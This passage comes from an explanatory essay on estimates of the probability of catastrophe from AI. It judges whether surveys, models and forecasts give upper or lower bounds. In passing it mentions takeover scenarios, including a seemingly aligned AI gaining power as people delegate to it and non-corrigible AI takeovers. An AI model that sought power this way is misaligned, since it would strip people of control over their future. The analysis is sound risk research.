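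Hanania then multiplies the 12% by 60%, the chance that a solution exists, and by another 60%, the chance that politics allows it, which gives 4%. The 4% is the probability of a catastrophe that people could have prevented. It leaves out about 8 percentage points of unpreventable doom, so it isn't an upper bound on P(D) even if the 12% is.

### Averages of different views

A group of modellers turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model in Analytica. Users can enter their own probabilities or those of his report's reviewers, whose median result was about 9%. The model multiplies these probabilities and combines the result with "outside view" arguments, which compare AI risk to broader categories. One compares advanced AI to a new species that displaces an older one. Others are based on how often past predictions of catastrophe or technological transformation came true. Users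 choose how much weight to give each view.

Someone who gives equal weight to Carlsmith's 5% and an outside-view estimate of 1% gets 3%. If the 1% is their full probability of doom on the outside view, 3% is a lower bound on their overall P(D), because Carlsmith's 5% leaves out some routes to catastrophe.

Workshop participants who discussed the model identified one such route. A system that seems aligned could gain power by entirely legitimate means as people delegate more to it, and it might never do the trillion dollars of damage that Carlsmith's fourth premise requires. Carlsmith thought that practically every catastrophe of this kind would satisfy that premise, so this route might make the gap between his product and P(D) larger than he allowed.

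The modellers also wanted to account for the opposite framing, in which survival requires several things to go right. Their model contained only Carlsmith's version, but they suggested comparing it with a second model that used this framing. Averaging the two results could produce a figure that is neither an upper nor a lower bound. If the conditions in Soares's example are sufficient but not necessary for survival, they give an upper bound on P(D) of 77.5%. The average of that and Carlsmith's lower bound of 5% is about 41%, but people whose P(D) is 20% or 60% can accept both bounds.

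An estimate can also be low because it uses an average, even if it leaves out no scenarios. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, surveyed 42 people in the AI risk community. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that AGI had been invented and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

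The author then created 5,000 imaginary forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers. Roughly half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results, while their ordinary average is around 15%.

To get the geometric mean of two numbers, one multiplies them and takes the square root, so a single very small number has a large effect. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the risk is 0.1% or 40%. The probability of doom is the ordinary average:

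(0.1% + 40%) / 2 = 20.05%.

The geometric mean of 0.1% and 40% is only 2%. It can't be the probability of doom, because the same method puts the probability of survival at about 77.4%, the geometric mean of 99.9% and 60%. The two probabilities would then add up to about 79.4% instead of 100%.

The Analytica model shows the same effect. As the user adds uncertainty about Carlsmith's premises, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. In a version that instead lists conditions for survival, the same uncertainty makes catastrophe look more likely. The modellers therefore called the apparent fall in risk an illusion.

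The essay emphasises the whole distribution and says we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That could matter to someone who can find out which kind of world we live in before choosing a policy, but for anyone else the probability of doom is still the arithmetic mean of the distribution.

Picking each answer independently may also make the average too low. Suppose half of a group gives 90% to each of two steps and the other half gives 10% to each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% for half the group and 1% for the rest, an average of 41%. Picking each answer independently gives an average of 25%. The author acknowledged that the method fails when the answers are correlated. Respondents' direct estimates of the probability of the whole event averaged 23.2%, above the 18.7% from multiplying.

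Separately, the essay leaves out an important group of catastrophes. One of its steps requires that nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity, and the average probability for this was 62.5%. By the average answers to the first three questions, someone does give AGI such a task in

97.2% × 72.8% × 37.5% ≈ 26.5%

of the futures with AGI. The essay excludes all of these because it is about AGI that gets out of control. If even a quarter of them ended in catastrophe, they would add 6.6 points.

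The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so 1.6% is still a correct but very loose lower bound for someone who accepts the survey answers. The figure is also conditional on AGI having been invented, so someone who gives AGI a 50% chance has to halve it before using it as a lower bound on P(D).

### What a direct answer can bound

Many published figures come from asking people for a single overall probability of catastrophe. The respondents are meant to account for every route to catastrophe and every way of surviving. They may forget some of either, so nobody can tell from the method whether the answer is too high or too low.

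AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The median answer to its general question about extinction or disempowerment was the 5% mentioned earlier, but the mean was 16.2% because some respondents gave very high answers. Neither figure is a bound, and both are now three years old.

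The choice of respondents can matter more than the choice of average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from the one in 2023. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, though the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a different selection effect, in which surveys of AI researchers include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. It also notes that the wording of a question can substantially change the answers.

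The 10% that Kauk got by asking language models the same question isn't a bound either. Each model also gave a brief explanation and chose the most likely cause from four categories, but a bound requires a separate probability for that cause.

A narrower question can produce a bound. By the rule for narrower and wider events, any one coherent respondent must accept that

P(extinction from AI by 2100) ≤ P(existential catastrophe from AI by 2100) ≤ P(D).

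This also holds for a group's median if the same people answer all the questions. If no one's answer to the narrower question is higher than their answer to the wider one, the narrower question's median can't be higher either.

Growiec and Prettner cite a figure of 0.38% from superforecasters and note that such figures typically refer to human extinction within this century. If this one does, it is a lower bound on the superforecasters' own P(D), because they could consistently give a much higher probability to permanent disempowerment or to extinction after 2100. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave answers implying 2.4% for a broader event with a later deadline, which is compatible with the 0.38% figure.

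Growiec and Prettner also report that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Humanity might recover from near-extinction, so 3% isn't necessarily a lower bound on P(D). The site's figures seem likely to be biased downward, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival won't be around to lose points, but that doesn't guarantee that the true figure is higher.

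A question that assumes powerful AI arrives can produce an upper bound. If T is the arrival of transformative AI, then

P(D) = P(T) × P(D | T) + P(not T) × P(D | not T).

P(D) is a weighted average of P(D | T) and P(D | not T), so if doom is more likely with transformative AI than without it, P(D | T) is an upper bound on P(D). Suppose someone puts the risk at 23.2% if transformative AI arrives and 1% if it doesn't. With a 70% chance that it arrives, P(D) is about 16.5%, so quoting the 23.2% as that person's P(D) overstates it.

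Other surveys ask about less severe disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical safety measures, the number fell to five. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in losses.

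Humanity could recover from most such disasters, so these figures aren't lower bounds on P(D). They aren't upper bounds either, because an existential catastrophe could happen after 2030. But an expert who gives a particular risk a 12% chance of causing this much harm by 2030 can't consistently give it more than a 12% chance of causing extinction by then.

### The estimates compared

| Estimate | What it leaves out | Direction |
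|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner: 0.01% to 95%, for illustration | Misuse, accidents and other doom without an AI takeover | Lower bound if takeovers by misaligned or non-corrigible AI always end in doom |
| Sienicki and Sienicki: no figure | Nothing, if it keeps the term for doom without a great disaster | Exact; a lower bound without that term |
| Hanania: 12% | Other objections, links between the objections, and doom when an objection is right | Upper bound only with conditional figures and objections that guarantee survival |
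| Analytica model: depends on the inputs and weights | Routes outside Carlsmith's premises | Lower bound if the outside view gives a full probability of doom; otherwise uncertain |
| *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*: 1.6% if AGI is invented | Deliberate misuse; the low figure itself comes from the geometric mean | Loose lower bound on the risk if AGI is invented |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers: median 5% | Whatever each respondent overlooked | Neither |
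| Kauk: 10% | Unknown | Neither |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% for extinction this century | Later extinction and catastrophes that people survive | Lower bound on the same people's P(D) |
| Any direct estimate that assumes transformative AI arrives | Futures in which it doesn't arrive | Upper bound for the same person if its arrival makes doom more likely |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*: more than 10% for each of 18 risks by 2030 | Later catastrophes; it also counts disasters from which humanity would recover | Neither |
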